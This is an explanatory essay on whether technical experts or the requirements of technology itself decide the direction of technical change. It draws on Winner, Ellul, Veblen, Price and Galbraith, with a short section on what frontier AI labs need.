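# Technocracy or technological imperative: who, or what, decides the direction of technology and of frontier AI

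## What does it mean to ask who, or what, governs technology?

For two centuries people have argued about who or what determines the course of technical change. One tradition holds that scientists, engineers and managers do, because they understand the machinery and so run the societies that depend on it. A rival tradition holds that these experts have little say, because they do what the technology requires to work, or what competition over it forces on them, and other people in their posts would have done much the same. Writers call rule by such experts technocracy, and the supposed compulsion on them the technological imperative. Both ideas now bear on artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies build the most capable systems and a few governments are in a position to interfere.

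In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) framed the disagreement as two questions, "Who governs?" and "What governs?" The first was already familiar. Robert Dahl had used it as the title of a 1961 book on power in an American city, and a reader commenting on *Reframing Technocracy*, an essay about Winner's book, remembered learning it as a student in 1982 as the central question of political science. Winner agreed that it mattered but thought it skewed the inquiry by leading investigators to compare the influence of persons and groups. Liberals and Marxists answered it differently but never doubted the question itself. With the second question, Winner asked whether there are conditions or requirements that prevail "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power".

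Asking who governs technology and asking what governs it can produce different answers. Suppose engineers fill every senior post in a country's electricity ministry, but any competent minister, engineer or lawyer, would have ordered the same power stations, because millions of homes already run on electricity and nobody will let them lose it. The engineers are then the answer to who governs, but the existing grid explains their decisions. Saint-Simon, the French social theorist, planned a society under a congress of industrialists, scientists and artists. Winner notes that he saw that if the plan worked, the congress would itself be subordinate to scientific principles. Later writers such as Lewis Mumford, Herbert Marcuse and Jacques Ellul went further, towards a picture of a technical order in which nobody really rules. Winner built his own theory on their work, but he offered it as an account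 of a growing tendency, not of every relationship in any existing society.

Technocracy, in its strict sense, is rule by people whose authority rests on technical knowledge rather than election, wealth or tradition. The engineer William H. Smyth is usually credited with giving the word its modern meaning in 1919. More loosely, it covers any arrangement that gives specialists a particular function, such as the power many countries give a central bank to set interest rates. The technical elite consists of the scientists, engineers and managers who would rule. Owners and politicians are separate categories, even when they have technical training, because their power comes from property or office. Without this distinction, a society would count as a technocracy by definition whenever a rich person in it knew some engineering.

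### Three meanings of "technological imperative"

The phrase "technological imperative" covers three claims, and arguments about it slide easily from one to another.

Winner used "technological imperative" to mean the requirements that a technology places on its surroundings. He defined technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A car is of little use without fuel, repair shops and roads, so a society that wants to drive has to supply them. Some of these conditions are instrumental, meaning the other devices, techniques and organisations that an apparatus needs to run. Others are economic, such as energy, materials, labour and information. A new technique can also create a scarce resource from something nobody had thought of as a resource, as transplant surgery did with human hearts.

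Winner argued that anyone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must also provide whatever that means requires. He compared this to having a child, and insisted that no occult force is at work. The argument does not oblige anyone to want the result in the first place. The pressure comes after the original choice and is partly due to ignorance, because people seldom know everything the choice will commit them to.

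A much bolder claim is that whatever people can build, they ought to build, or will. Its slogan comes from the planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan, whose paper *The Triumph of Technology* (1967) is subtitled "'Can' implies 'Ought'". This reverses the principle, which philosophers usually credit to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan saw the reversal as a problem. In the version published as a book chapter, *The Triumph of Technology* calls its title "almost a riddle" and recommends that planners settle norms first and then ask what is feasible in their light. Writers also credit a version of the maxim to Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography. In *The Revolution of Hope* (1968), the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made it one of two principles of the modern technological system. In Biancoli's (1988) summary, these are that people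 must make whatever is technologically possible and that they must maximise efficiency and production.

The claims that a technology "ought to", "must" or "will" be built are different, and evidence against one may not refute the others. "Ought" expresses a norm that engineers or politicians might hold, "must" a compulsion, and "will" a forecast. A shelved aeroplane refutes the forecast that whatever can be built will be built, but it is little evidence of whether the designers felt a duty to finish it.

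The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1977) stated the compulsion most bluntly in *The Technological System*: "Anything that can be done must be done." He asserted that this held without exception, but in the same discussion he conceded that there were very rare refusals and named one, the American decision to give up a supersonic passenger plane. A rule with rare exceptions is still useful, but it describes a tendency, and we would want to know how rare the exceptions are. Winner, who drew heavily on Ellul's earlier book *The Technological Society*, complained that its arguments were constructed so that no counterexample could refute them.

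Better evidence for a pull of this kind comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. At his 1954 security hearing, in testimony that Winner quotes, Oppenheimer explained why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. He said the 1949 programme made doubtful technical sense, so one could argue against it, but by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Winner concluded that technical accomplishment had become a temptation no person could reasonably be expected to resist. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one person's testimony. In January 1950, before the 1951 design existed, President Truman had already ordered work on the weapon to continue. The testimony is good evidence about why a leading scientist stopped objecting, but it does little to explain why the United States built the bomb.

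The remaining claim is that competition forces rivals to build. People often put it as "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and Winner raises it when discussing the molecular biologists who suspended part of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975. At their meetings, people repeatedly pointed out that high-school students, or investigators with no interest in ethics or safeguards, might soon be able to use the techniques. Winner added that the argument can support more than one conclusion.

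In practice, competition and "can implies ought" look alike because both end with the technology being built. Ellul denied that there was any real difference. He thought that a passion for technology drives development, and that people cite the arms race, national defence and the profit motive afterwards to feel that they chose. One way to distinguish the two is to ask what a developer would do without a rival. A developer driven only by competition would stop, or at least slow down, if every competitor made a verifiable promise to do the same, while one driven by "can implies ought" would carry on alone. Oppenheimer's account gives some support to the second pattern. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, so the rival was there throughout, and what changed by 1951 was the design.

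### How determinism differs

Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Winner reduced the strongest version of the claim about society to two hypotheses. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and the second is that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both without reservation. The anthropologist Leslie White did, and he pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top. Karl Marx famously wrote that the handmill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist, but Winner reads him as meaning that people acted on what was possible and necessary in their time, within limits set by the available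 technology.

The standard objections are strong. Climate, geography, religion, markets and political structure also change societies, and nobody has found a way to isolate one cause and show that it outweighs the rest. Societies also shape technology. Japanese tools, for example, differ from Italian or American tools for roughly the same job. Critics also object that a new device only creates an option, which people may decline. Winner granted these difficulties but thought that scholars used them as an excuse to stop thinking. Railways and electrification plainly shaped the specific forms of modern life, and saying that "many factors were involved" explains very little about how.

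None of the three imperatives entails determinism. Requirements bind only those who have already chosen a goal. "Can implies ought" concerns whether a technology comes into existence, not what it then does to society. Competition is itself a social relation, so the same device might put no pressure on anyone in a world with a single state or a single firm. Technology could also shape society to a very great degree without any of these imperatives, which is perhaps more troubling. A few people might be entirely free in what they build, and so govern technology, while everyone else has to live in the society that results.

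### Direction, and a test of power

The direction of technology includes what people build, in what order, how fast, in what form and for what use, and who or what decides can differ for each.

| Part of direction | The decision in the town | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| What | A bridge, a tunnel or the old ferry | The council |
| Order | The bridge before or after the new school | The council, within what lenders allow |
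| Pace | Two years of work or five | The contractor and the lenders |
| Form | An arch, a beam or cables | The engineer, within the budget |
| Use | Lorries, or only walkers and bicycles | The council at first, later the people who cross |

Asking only whether "the engineer" or "the council" controls the bridge will get a muddled answer. Much of the quarrel over technocracy may arise in the same way, because one side is thinking about the form a technology takes and the other about what gets built and whether to build it at all.

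Ellul used two cases to argue that technical people are not free to choose even the form of a technology, where they seem freest. In nuclear power, the United States chose reactors that run on enriched uranium, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs. According to Ellul, the French and British had to accept, after much testing and expense, that only the enriched kind was usable. In television, France alone adopted an 819-line picture in 1947, then had to abandon it for the common 625-line standard when colour arrived. Ellul concluded that the technology had determined the outcome in both cases. But the cases also show governments choosing a form for their own reasons and keeping it for years. The reactors were given up because of their performance. France gave up its television standard because other countries had settled on a different one,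 a reason that had as much to do with those countries' choices as with engineering.

The most useful test of who holds power over any of these decisions is counterfactual. A person or group has power over direction to the extent that the outcome would differ if they wanted something else. Suppose the town's engineer comes to believe that there should be no bridge. She resigns, the council hires another engineer, and the bridge opens a few months late. She can delay the bridge, but she has almost no power over whether it is built. If she instead comes to prefer an arch to cables, the town gets an arch. She has a good deal of power over the bridge's form, within limits set by the width of the river, the strength of steel and the budget.

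Getting what one wants is not evidence of power on this test. An engineer who wants a bridge, in a town that was going to build one anyway, is lucky rather than powerful. A senior title is not evidence of power either, unless the outcome depends on what its holder wants.

If nine councillors vote unanimously for the bridge, no one councillor could have stopped it by voting the other way, though five of them together could have. Applying the test only to individuals would therefore wrongly imply that nobody on the council had any power. The test has to cover groups as well, and take into account whether their members could in fact act together. Firms in a race may be in a similar position, able to change the result jointly but not alone, except that they have no chamber to meet in and no binding vote.

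The test depends on what would happen if people wanted something different, and Ellul would have objected that they cannot. He argued that technical society forms their wishes, so the choice, though formally theirs, could not have gone another way. This is a serious objection to calling such people free, but a weaker one to calling them powerful. A councillor whose upbringing made her love bridges still decides whether the town has one, and anyone who wants to prevent it has to persuade or replace her. Ellul's objection does show that "who" and "what" can both have true answers about a single decision. The first names the person on whom the outcome depends, and the second explains why that person, or anyone likely to get the job, wants what they want. If no person and no workable group passes the test, only the second kind of answer is left.

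### Frontier AI and what it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models of the day, and a frontier lab is a company that develops them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A frontier lab needs very large numbers of specialised chips to provide the computing capacity, or compute, for training models and running them for users. The data centres that house these chips use electricity on the scale of heavy industry, so the lab also needs power stations and grid connections, which can take years to arrange. It needs money from investors, a parent company or lenders well before its models have earned it back. It also needs researchers who know how to train models at this scale, and there are few of them. These are requirements in Winner's sense because they bind a company once it has decided to compete at the frontier, but they do not explain why it decided to. Only the researchers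 and the managers who direct their work belong to the technical elite as defined above. The chips, electricity and money come largely from manufacturers, utilities and investors, who have purposes of their own.

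## Have technical experts ever ruled?

The idea that people who understand technology will end up governing is about four centuries old, much older than the word "technocracy". The argument for it has changed little. According to this argument, a society comes to depend on complicated technology for its food, energy, transport and defence, and only people with long training understand that technology. Everyone else depends on these experts, which gives the experts power, and the public comes to accept their authority because their work visibly succeeds. Birth, wealth and votes matter less and less because they don't keep the technology running.

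The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people gain power because others depend on them. People also depend on farm workers and sewage crews, and neither group has ever governed a country. Indispensable workers gain power only if they can stop work together and are hard to replace. The better writers in this tradition noticed the problem, and much of the tradition's history consists of attempts to get around it.

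### From Bacon's island to Burnham's managers

The English philosopher Francis Bacon left his story *New Atlantis* unfinished at his death in 1626. In it, sailors reach an island whose most honoured institution is a research academy, Salomon's House. The island has a king and city governors, but one of the academy's Fathers tells the visitors that its members keep some discoveries secret, some of them even from the state. That gives the academy great power, because a government cannot forbid, fund or redirect an invention it does not know about. Winner was less sure than most readers that the island is a perfect scientific society. He pointed out that Bacon shows an obedient, secretive people who recite that they are happy, but never explains why they should be.

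Saint-Simon turned the idea into a constitution. He thought the leaders of the French Revolution had wasted their efforts on improving the machinery of government, when they should have put administration above it. The parliament he proposed had three chambers. In the Chamber of Inventions, two hundred engineers and a few poets, painters, architects and musicians would draw up the basic plan for all of France. Mathematicians and pure scientists in the Chamber of Review would judge the plan, and practising industrialists in the Chamber of Deputies would carry it out. Members would qualify by professional competence rather than by election. Scientists deserved their place, he wrote, because they can predict, which makes them "superior to all other men". The industrialists, on whom the whole plan depended, fit awkwardly into this scheme because many of them owed their position to owning a business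 as well as to knowledge.

A century later, the American economist Thorstein Veblen wanted businessmen removed from the management of industry. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he wrote that engineers and other technicians plan and carry out the work, while businessmen, acting for the owners, hold output down to whatever level earns the most. He called this restriction "sabotage". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Who Sabotaged the American Economy?* applies the word to a company that took millions of dollars of public money to supply ventilators, delivered none, and then demanded release from the contract. According to industry observers and officials, a cheaper ventilator would have cut into the company's profits from its existing ones.

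According to Veblen, technicians had the initiative, but businessmen had "a running veto power" because they employed the technicians and could dismiss them, and because the technicians worked as scattered individuals. He thought that if the technicians agreed among themselves, they could halt the country's industry within a few weeks. They could then cancel all corporate securities and hand industry to a small council of engineers and experts in transport and distribution, advised by economists, with nobody from business in any responsible post. One piece of evidence he offered was a rise in output per worker during the First World War, which he attributed to businessmen having less control over their technicians. But a war economy differs from a peacetime one in many other ways.

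Veblen opened the chapter containing this plan by stating that "there need be no fear, and no hope" of a revolution in America under existing circumstances, though readers have often taken him to be forecasting one. He argued that the engineers were loyal to their employers, and that the public trusted businessmen and regarded technicians as "over-specialized cranks". Workers in transport and heavy industry had little contact or sympathy with the engineers, and without the workers' support an engineers' strike would bring only a period of hardship. By the counterfactual test, Veblen's engineers would have enormous power if they acted as a group but almost none individually, and he denied that such a group existed.

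James Burnham, an American political writer and former Trotskyist, avoided this difficulty in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) by arguing that no revolt was needed. He expected the managers who already ran the firms to become the new rulers. He thought the owners had more or less left of their own accord and were to be found "on yachts and beaches, in casinos". But absent owners can still dismiss managers, so their absence is poor evidence that they have lost control.

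### Five signs of a ruling elite

By the 1960s political scientists had a standard test for such claims. As Winner summarises it, they looked for five signs that a group forms an elite: its members come from similar social backgrounds, share an ideology, want power in general, can communicate and act together, and have direct access to positions of command.

Scientists, engineers, industrial managers and bureaucrats had access, to varying degrees, and more influence over policy than their small numbers would suggest, but they had little else on the list. They didn't share a social position or an ideology, and when they organised, it was to defend their professions. Most showed no wish to govern. In France, where the debate centred on technically trained people in or near high office, Jean Meynaud concluded that technocracy had not gained "completely preponderant control of government action"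 in any regime of the time. In the United States, Victor Ferkiss ranked scientists as one interest among many and "far from the strongest". The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who believed a business upper class governed America, thought its members picked the experts and told them what to do.

The five signs indicate a cohesive group that seeks power, so they are a fair test of whether anything like Saint-Simon's parliament had come about. They are a weaker test of who holds power. A hereditary nobility could show all five signs and change nothing, while specialists who have never met and only want to do their jobs well could decide a policy between them because nobody else understands it.

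Engineers have also held high office in large numbers without creating a technocracy in the strict sense. In the early 2000s they filled almost all the top posts in China, but they had risen through the Communist Party and owed their authority to it. In the Soviet Union in the 1920s, a movement that included the engineer Peter Palchinsky argued for giving engineers a larger role in directing industrialisation. Stalin's government executed Palchinsky in 1929 and put other leading engineers on trial for conspiracy the following year.

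The best-known attempt to put experts in charge of North America failed partly because the experts did not support it. Howard Scott, who drew heavily on Veblen, founded Technocracy Incorporated in January 1933, during the Depression. He wanted engineers to run the whole economy and to replace money with energy certificates, so that goods would be priced by the energy used to make them. Newspapers had covered these ideas heavily for the previous six months, but the coverage turned to ridicule after Scott gave a confusing speech on national radio. The American Engineering Council, which represented the engineers Scott wanted to put in power, accused the technocrats of using questionable data and drawing unwarranted conclusions. Scott's followers carried on for decades, wearing grey suits and driving grey cars. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial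 Intelligence*, blames the failure on the movement's insignia, salutes and military bearing, which reminded people too much of fascism. Winner thought the bigger problem was that the technicians themselves had ignored the movement, as Veblen had expected.

President Eisenhower nevertheless warned in his farewell address in January 1961 that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific technological elite". He had shown no such worry in a 1946 memorandum, in which he advised that scientists and industrialists would contribute more to the Army if it gave them as few detailed directions as possible. His warning is not evidence that experts had captured policy, but "captive" describes a situation that the five signs would miss, in which politicians keep their offices but can no longer judge the advice they receive. In the 1960s, Don K. Price and John Kenneth Galbraith rebuilt the theory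 of technocracy around situations like this, without assuming that experts formed a ruling class.

### Price's four estates

Price, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Scientific Estate* (1965) that science had changed the American constitution without a formal amendment. The government now paid for so much research and development that the line between public and private had blurred. Policy emerged from dealings among scientists, professionals, administrators and politicians, rather than from Congress and the president alone. Politicians still made the final decisions, though others often initiated the policies. He also thought that knowledge had come to matter more than property.

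Borrowing a medieval term, Price called these four groups estates.

| Estate | Who belongs to it | To whom or what its members answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | Researchers in pure science | The truth, by the standards of their disciplines |
| Professional | Engineers, doctors and others who apply science | A client or employer, within standards that the profession sets |
| Administrative | Managers in government and in companies | Politicians or company directors |
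| Political | Elected leaders | The voters |

Price arranged the estates along a line from truth to power. The closer an estate is to truth, the more freedom and self-government it deserves. The closer it is to power, the less its members may organise as a closed body and the more they must submit to the electorate's decisions. Under this rule, an astronomer may study what she likes, and only other astronomers judge whether she is right. An engineer who designs a dam falls in between, because her profession can decide what counts as a safe dam but not whether to flood the valley. Price believed that the four estates checked one another much as the branches of government do, since each defended its own authority and none could work without the rest.

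This is attractive as a principle, but Winner complained that Price also believed the system already worked exactly as it should. The checks had no legal force. They depended on each estate respecting what the others knew, and the politicians knew very little that the other three needed. Price's remedy was better advice for the president and Congress, which would mean more experts. He expected almost nothing from ordinary citizens, whom he described as content to be left alone with "tranquilizers and television".

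Winner also objected that Price saw government and business merging but did not pursue the possible consequences. Critics of military procurement such as H. L. Nieburg had shown that contracts for advanced weapons often lacked firm specifications and paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, so waste and delay could increase a company's income. Officials, politicians, managers and scientists all had reasons to keep such projects going, so the four estates were spending public money together instead of checking one another.

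Winner may have underrated politicians, who can refuse to fund a technology without understanding the science, as Congress did when it stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner. Coming up with an alternative is much harder for them. If every proposal they see comes from the same few laboratories and contractors, they have real power to reject a project but very little to get a different one built.

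### Galbraith's technostructure

Galbraith (1967), an economist and a colleague of Price's at Harvard, argued in *The New Industrial State* that power over large companies had passed from their owners and top managers to a large body of specialists, which he called the technostructure. It included everyone who brought specialised knowledge, talent or experience to group decisions, from senior executives to engineers, planners and market analysts, but not people who simply followed instructions.

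Galbraith argued that companies have to plan because a new car or jet aircraft takes years of work and a great deal of money before anyone buys one. No single person knows enough to do the planning, so committees of specialists pool what they know. A chief executive who overrules them is substituting a guess for information, and sensible executives learn not to. Galbraith compared the executives' formal approval to a monarch's "royal assent". His cautionary example was Henry Ford, who insisted on personal control into the 1940s with disastrous results.

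According to Skidelsky (1996), in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, the specialists' own aims were chiefly security for themselves and growth for the firm. Profits had to be high enough to keep the shareholders quiet, but beyond that, Galbraith thought, the technostructure preferred expansion and technical virtuosity to the largest possible dividend.

Galbraith's "revised sequence" is the part of his theory that matters most for the direction of technology. In the textbook account, or "accepted sequence", consumers' wants come first, and firms adjust their products to what people buy. In his account, large firms reverse this order. Their specialists decide what they would like to make with the designs and technology available, then use advertising and consumer credit to ensure that it sells. Kansas State University's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his remark that General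 Motors made about half of all American cars, so that its designs "do not reflect the current mode, but are the current mode". Something similar happened in weapons procurement, where the government was a steady customer that planned far ahead and protected the company against loss.

Friedrich Hayek had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that people learn nearly all wants beyond the most basic, including the love of music and literature, and that these wants are no less important for being learned. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses such wants as trivial, but it doesn't settle whether a car maker taught people to want what it had already decided to build, which is the question that matters for who directs technology. The revised sequence would fail as a general rule if large firms often lost money on products they had advertised heavily. In a foreword to the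 2007 edition, Galbraith's son James, also an economist, conceded that such planning sometimes goes wrong, "but not often".

A deeper difficulty is that, in Galbraith's theory, the requirements of technology decide its direction, rather than the specialists. Galbraith had presented the theory on British radio in the BBC's *The Reith Lectures 1966*, opening with a talk titled "Planning and the Technological Imperative". His specialists plan because advanced technology requires planning. As Winner reads him, if the specialists in one company failed to do what the technology required, those in another company would do it instead. If so, the specialists in any single firm have little power over direction, however free their committees look from outside. Galbraith did leave "some range of choice" over the goals that the technostructure serves, and hoped that scientists and university teachers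 would press for better ones. Winner replied that, on Galbraith's own evidence, industry and the state already paid for much of what these people did.

Winner also objected that Galbraith could make the specialists look so powerful only by playing down the owners. Galbraith described shareholders as too numerous, disorganised and satisfied to interfere. This idea was already old. *Government and the Corporations*, The New Republic's review of Galbraith's book, called the technostructure a new label for something students of the corporation already recognised. Winner asked whether owners and financiers might set tacit limits on what the specialists could do, and left the question open.

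The British political theorist Ralph Miliband (1968), in *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism*, cited a *Fortune* article which found that an individual or a single family held a controlling share in about 150 of the 500 largest American industrial companies, counting only holdings of at least 10 per cent. Managers also had more reason to think like owners than Galbraith supposed. The chairman of General Motors held only 0.017 per cent of the company, but his shares were worth about $3.9 million. Miliband concluded that experts work out how to carry out a policy but do not choose it.

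His figures refute the claim that controlling owners had all but disappeared. But about 350 companies had no controlling owner at that threshold, and a shareholding cannot show who chose a company's products. Settling that question would require a record of cases in which owners and specialists disagreed, and of who got their way. Miliband complained that Galbraith had offered no concrete evidence for his view of top managers as figureheads, but Miliband's own evidence was mostly about who held shares.

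James Galbraith conceded that his father had not foreseen how strongly finance would reassert itself. High interest rates in the early 1980s gave bankers a say in which companies survived. But he argued that bankers could not understand the technical work central to a large company, so they could wreck the company but not run it. Veblen had said much the same of the businessmen and their veto. James Galbraith also denied that Bill Gates proved the return of the controlling owner, since Microsoft's products were "the work of large and awkward committees". That may be true, but a founder can decide which products the committees work on and still leave the design to them.

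### Experts inside democracies

Recent scholars more often ask how much a democracy can hand over to experts and remain a democracy. Jańczuk reports that Stefan Rummens, in 2024, distinguished a strict and a loose sense of technocracy by what makes decisions legitimate. In the strict sense, decisions are legitimate because experts know the common good. In the loose sense, which he calls a "technocratic style" of government, they are legitimate because elected politicians gave the experts a mandate. A central bank fits this style if a legislature sets its mandate and can change it. But the distinction concerns who may take the power back, and until they do, the interest rate depends on what the bank's experts want.

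In 1977 Robert Putnam described a "technocratic mentality". People who have it distrust politicians, think that technical methods should replace politics, and put progress and productivity ahead of questions about who gets what. They tend to regard social conflict as a misunderstanding that better analysis would clear up. Sometimes it is, but an engineer who can calculate how many homes a dam will flood and how much electricity it will produce can't calculate how many homes the electricity is worth. Putnam found technocrats on both the left and the right, so this mentality doesn't supply a common ideology, one of the missing signs of an elite.

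Jańczuk also describes three ways of combining expertise with democracy, taken from Richard Olson. The European Union lets experts decide narrow matters, such as monetary policy or limits on radiation exposure for nuclear workers, and gives elected bodies a larger role in broader ones. The Danish Board of Technology held nineteen conferences in the 1980s and 1990s at which citizens questioned experts about subjects such as genetic engineering and food irradiation. In community-based research, residents and scientists plan and carry out studies together. An American health institute held sixteen town meetings between 1998 and 2003 to find partners and common interests for such work. These efforts may well have made citizens better informed, but showing that they gave citizens power would require an example of a decision that came out differently because of them.

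Jańczuk believes AI has revived interest in technocracy. Her examples of technology entering politics include Elon Musk's appointment as an adviser to the US government in January 2025. Musk is a poor example of rule by experts, because he owed his position to his companies and wealth, and a president appointed him.

So technical experts have not ruled as a group, and outside a few small movements they have rarely tried to. The part of the old argument that survives is Price and Galbraith's shared claim that many important decisions have moved into committees, agencies and laboratories where people count only if they can contribute technical knowledge. Winner compared this to making expertise a qualification for voting, and said that the average citizen, the consumer, the small shareholder and the home-grown politician had lost the vote. No ruling class had to expel them, because they could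 not follow the discussion. The experts who remain are still constrained, since colleagues may outvote an engineer and an owner may dismiss her. But outsiders seldom learn which options the experts rejected.

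## Can a technology impose demands that nobody chose?

Experts often defend a decision by saying that the technology left them no choice. If they are right, it matters much less who decides, because any competent person would have made the same decision.

As Winner argued, choosing a means commits people to supplying whatever it needs, or "the means to the means". Those things have requirements of their own, so the commitments spread, often to people who had no part in the original choice. A hospital may want only X-ray images, but the scanner it buys also needs a steady electricity supply, a shielded room and a technician. The technician needs training, which somebody has to pay for.

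The hospital needs a shielded room only if it wants images and gets them from this kind of scanner. Anyone who dislikes a requirement can give up the result, look for another way to get it, or find a different way to provide what the technology needs. A technology imposes a demand in a strong sense only when each of these options is either impossible or unacceptable to everyone. Much of the disagreement about technological imperatives is about how often that happens.

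Winner thought technologies often impose demands that nobody chose, partly because people come to depend on particular means for their survival. Once homes and water pumps run on electricity, the need for more power stations becomes a moral claim, and anyone who disputes it sounds malicious or mad. But the pumps need only a certain amount of electricity, and total demand also depends on prices, how well houses are insulated, and which appliances people buy. A planner who treats the demand forecast as fixed has therefore already made some choices for everyone.

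### From spinning machines to railways

Winner's main historical example comes from David Landes, an economic historian who described the Industrial Revolution as a chain of such requirements. Textile machines created a new demand for energy, and so for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines contained a lot of iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam also made possible the factory city, whose mills, water pipes and sewers needed more iron. Moving all these goods required better transport. Railways and steamships used yet more iron and fuel, and they opened new markets for cloth, which increased the demand for textile machines.

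A technology can lead to a result that nobody chose, through many smaller decisions that people did make. A mill owner who bought a steam engine chose to buy coal, but he didn't plan the industrial city that Manchester became.

Some steps in the chain were also less necessary than others. A steam engine needs fuel, but many early cotton mills powered their spinning machines with water wheels instead of steam. Landes wrote that an "opportunity" and the new technology together produced the railway, which is a weaker claim than that factories required it. Canals and coastal ships were already carrying heavy goods.

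People sometimes adjust to a technology before it arrives. The economist W. W. Rostow wrote that people in a modernising country must loosen their ties to family and region and accept being judged by how well they do specialised jobs. Winner remarked that in such countries the effects come, in a certain sense, before the cause. This is an odd sort of compulsion, since the factories that supposedly require the change don't exist yet. The government is copying countries that have them, and it can presumably copy some features and leave out others.

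Galbraith traced how requirements spread inside a single company by comparing two cars. The Ford Motor Company was founded in June 1903 and had a car on the market that October. It had about 125 workers and $28,000 raised in cash. The Mustang, which Ford launched in 1964, took three and a half years to prepare and cost $9 million for engineering and styling and $50 million for tooling. By then Ford employed 317,000 people.

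Galbraith explained the difference by noting that nobody can apply metallurgy to a whole car. A metallurgist can improve the engine block and a chemist can improve the paint, so the company has to divide the work until each piece falls within some specialist's knowledge. Dividing the work and recombining it takes more time and capital, and requires specialists, an organisation to co-ordinate them, and planning. The commitment also becomes inflexible, because the tools and knowledge for one task are of little use for another.

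This inflexibility matters most for the direction of technology. The Dodge brothers' machine shop made the engine and chassis of the first Ford, but it could have worked just as well on bicycles, and Galbraith thought it could have switched from petrol engines to steam in a few hours. By contrast, for about eighteen months before the Mustang's launch, Ford could not have changed the car much without redoing a large part of the work.

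Weapons show the same pattern on a larger scale. In March 1587, Philip II of Spain decided to invade England, although he had no navy. Merchant ships could make up most of the fleet, and 130 ships sailed in May 1588. Galbraith estimated that a leading industrial country would need at least twenty years to build a modern fleet of that size. No company can carry the risk of such a project alone, so Galbraith attributed weapons makers' reliance on the state to "technological compulsions" rather than to ideology.

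But Ford brought some of the compulsion on itself by deciding to launch a new model. Metallurgy did not require a car of the Mustang's shape in 1964, and Volkswagen sold the Beetle in much the same shape for decades. Galbraith shows convincingly what Ford had to do once it had decided to mass-produce a new car, but he says much less about why it had to make that decision.

### Does the best method choose itself?

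Ellul made a much stronger claim in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010) reprints a passage in which he denied that people choose between techniques at all. He argued that they can decide only for the most efficient one, so the technique in effect selects itself. In his view, the human being is merely "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques", and a machine could do the same job.

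This is roughly right for some decisions. If two pumps cost the same, last equally long and raise the same amount of water, but one burns less fuel, choosing that one takes little judgement. But real pumps usually differ in more than one respect. If one burns less fuel and the other is easier for a village mechanic to mend, nobody can calculate which is more efficient until somebody decides how much easier repairs matter compared with saving fuel. Ellul wrote that people give up a method that is excellent from one point of view only because it proves less efficient from another, but he didn't explain why the second point of view should take priority.

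The most efficient technique can also differ from place to place. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes recalled American engineers who insisted on using their own insulation for power lines in India. The Indians warned that local insects would destroy it. The engineers replied that it was the best available, but the insulation failed.

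*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) gives an example that is harder still for Ellul to explain. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then McCormick had used them to break the skilled moulders' union, as he had intended. Ellul could reply that the machines were an efficient way to break a union. But if any machine that achieves its buyer's aim counts as efficient, efficiency doesn't explain why the buyer had that aim.

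The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that calling Ellul a doomsayer is unfair, because his wider work carries a message of freedom and hope. If so, the passage is perhaps best read as a warning about people who have stopped asking what they want, rather than as a description of every engineer.

### When people adjust the goal to the tool

Winner restated the worry behind Ellul's claim in a form that is easier to check. He called it reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In reverse adaptation, people come to want whatever their existing tools do well, though they usually suppose that they decide what they want first and then pick a tool for it.

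One of his cases was the College Entrance Examination Board, whose tests American pupils sat before applying to university. A computer marked the tests, so they could measure only what a pupil could show by filling in squares with a pencil during a four-hour examination. The tests were meant to find out what pupils had learned, but they came to influence what schools taught. Teachers and pupils soon learned what earned marks, and it was not unusual for pupils in their last year to spend most of their time practising it. By the 1970s, people were concerned that basic writing was getting worse because the tests didn't measure it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the Board tested it.

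Winner's evidence is thin, since he cites people's concern about writing rather than a comparison of pupils' work before and after. Still, the case shows how a demand can arise without anyone wanting it, since writing could get worse without anyone at the Board wanting that. But the official's remark implies that the Board could have addressed the problem by adding a writing test.

Organisations can adjust their purposes in the same way. After NASA, the American space agency, landed people on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars and Venus, and a new aircraft system. Winner noticed that every proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up the team. NASA had the means and was looking for a purpose, but it could not give itself one, and Congress let its budget fall far below the peak of the mid-1960s.

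### The bicycle and the factory child

Sociologists of technology questioned whether there is usually one best means. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) borrowed a rule from some sociologists of science, who insisted on explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist uses the same kind of explanation for why scientists came to believe in X-rays, which exist, and why some believed in N-rays, which don't. Applied to machines, the rule means that "it worked better" cannot by itself explain why a design succeeded, because people first had to agree on what the machine was for.

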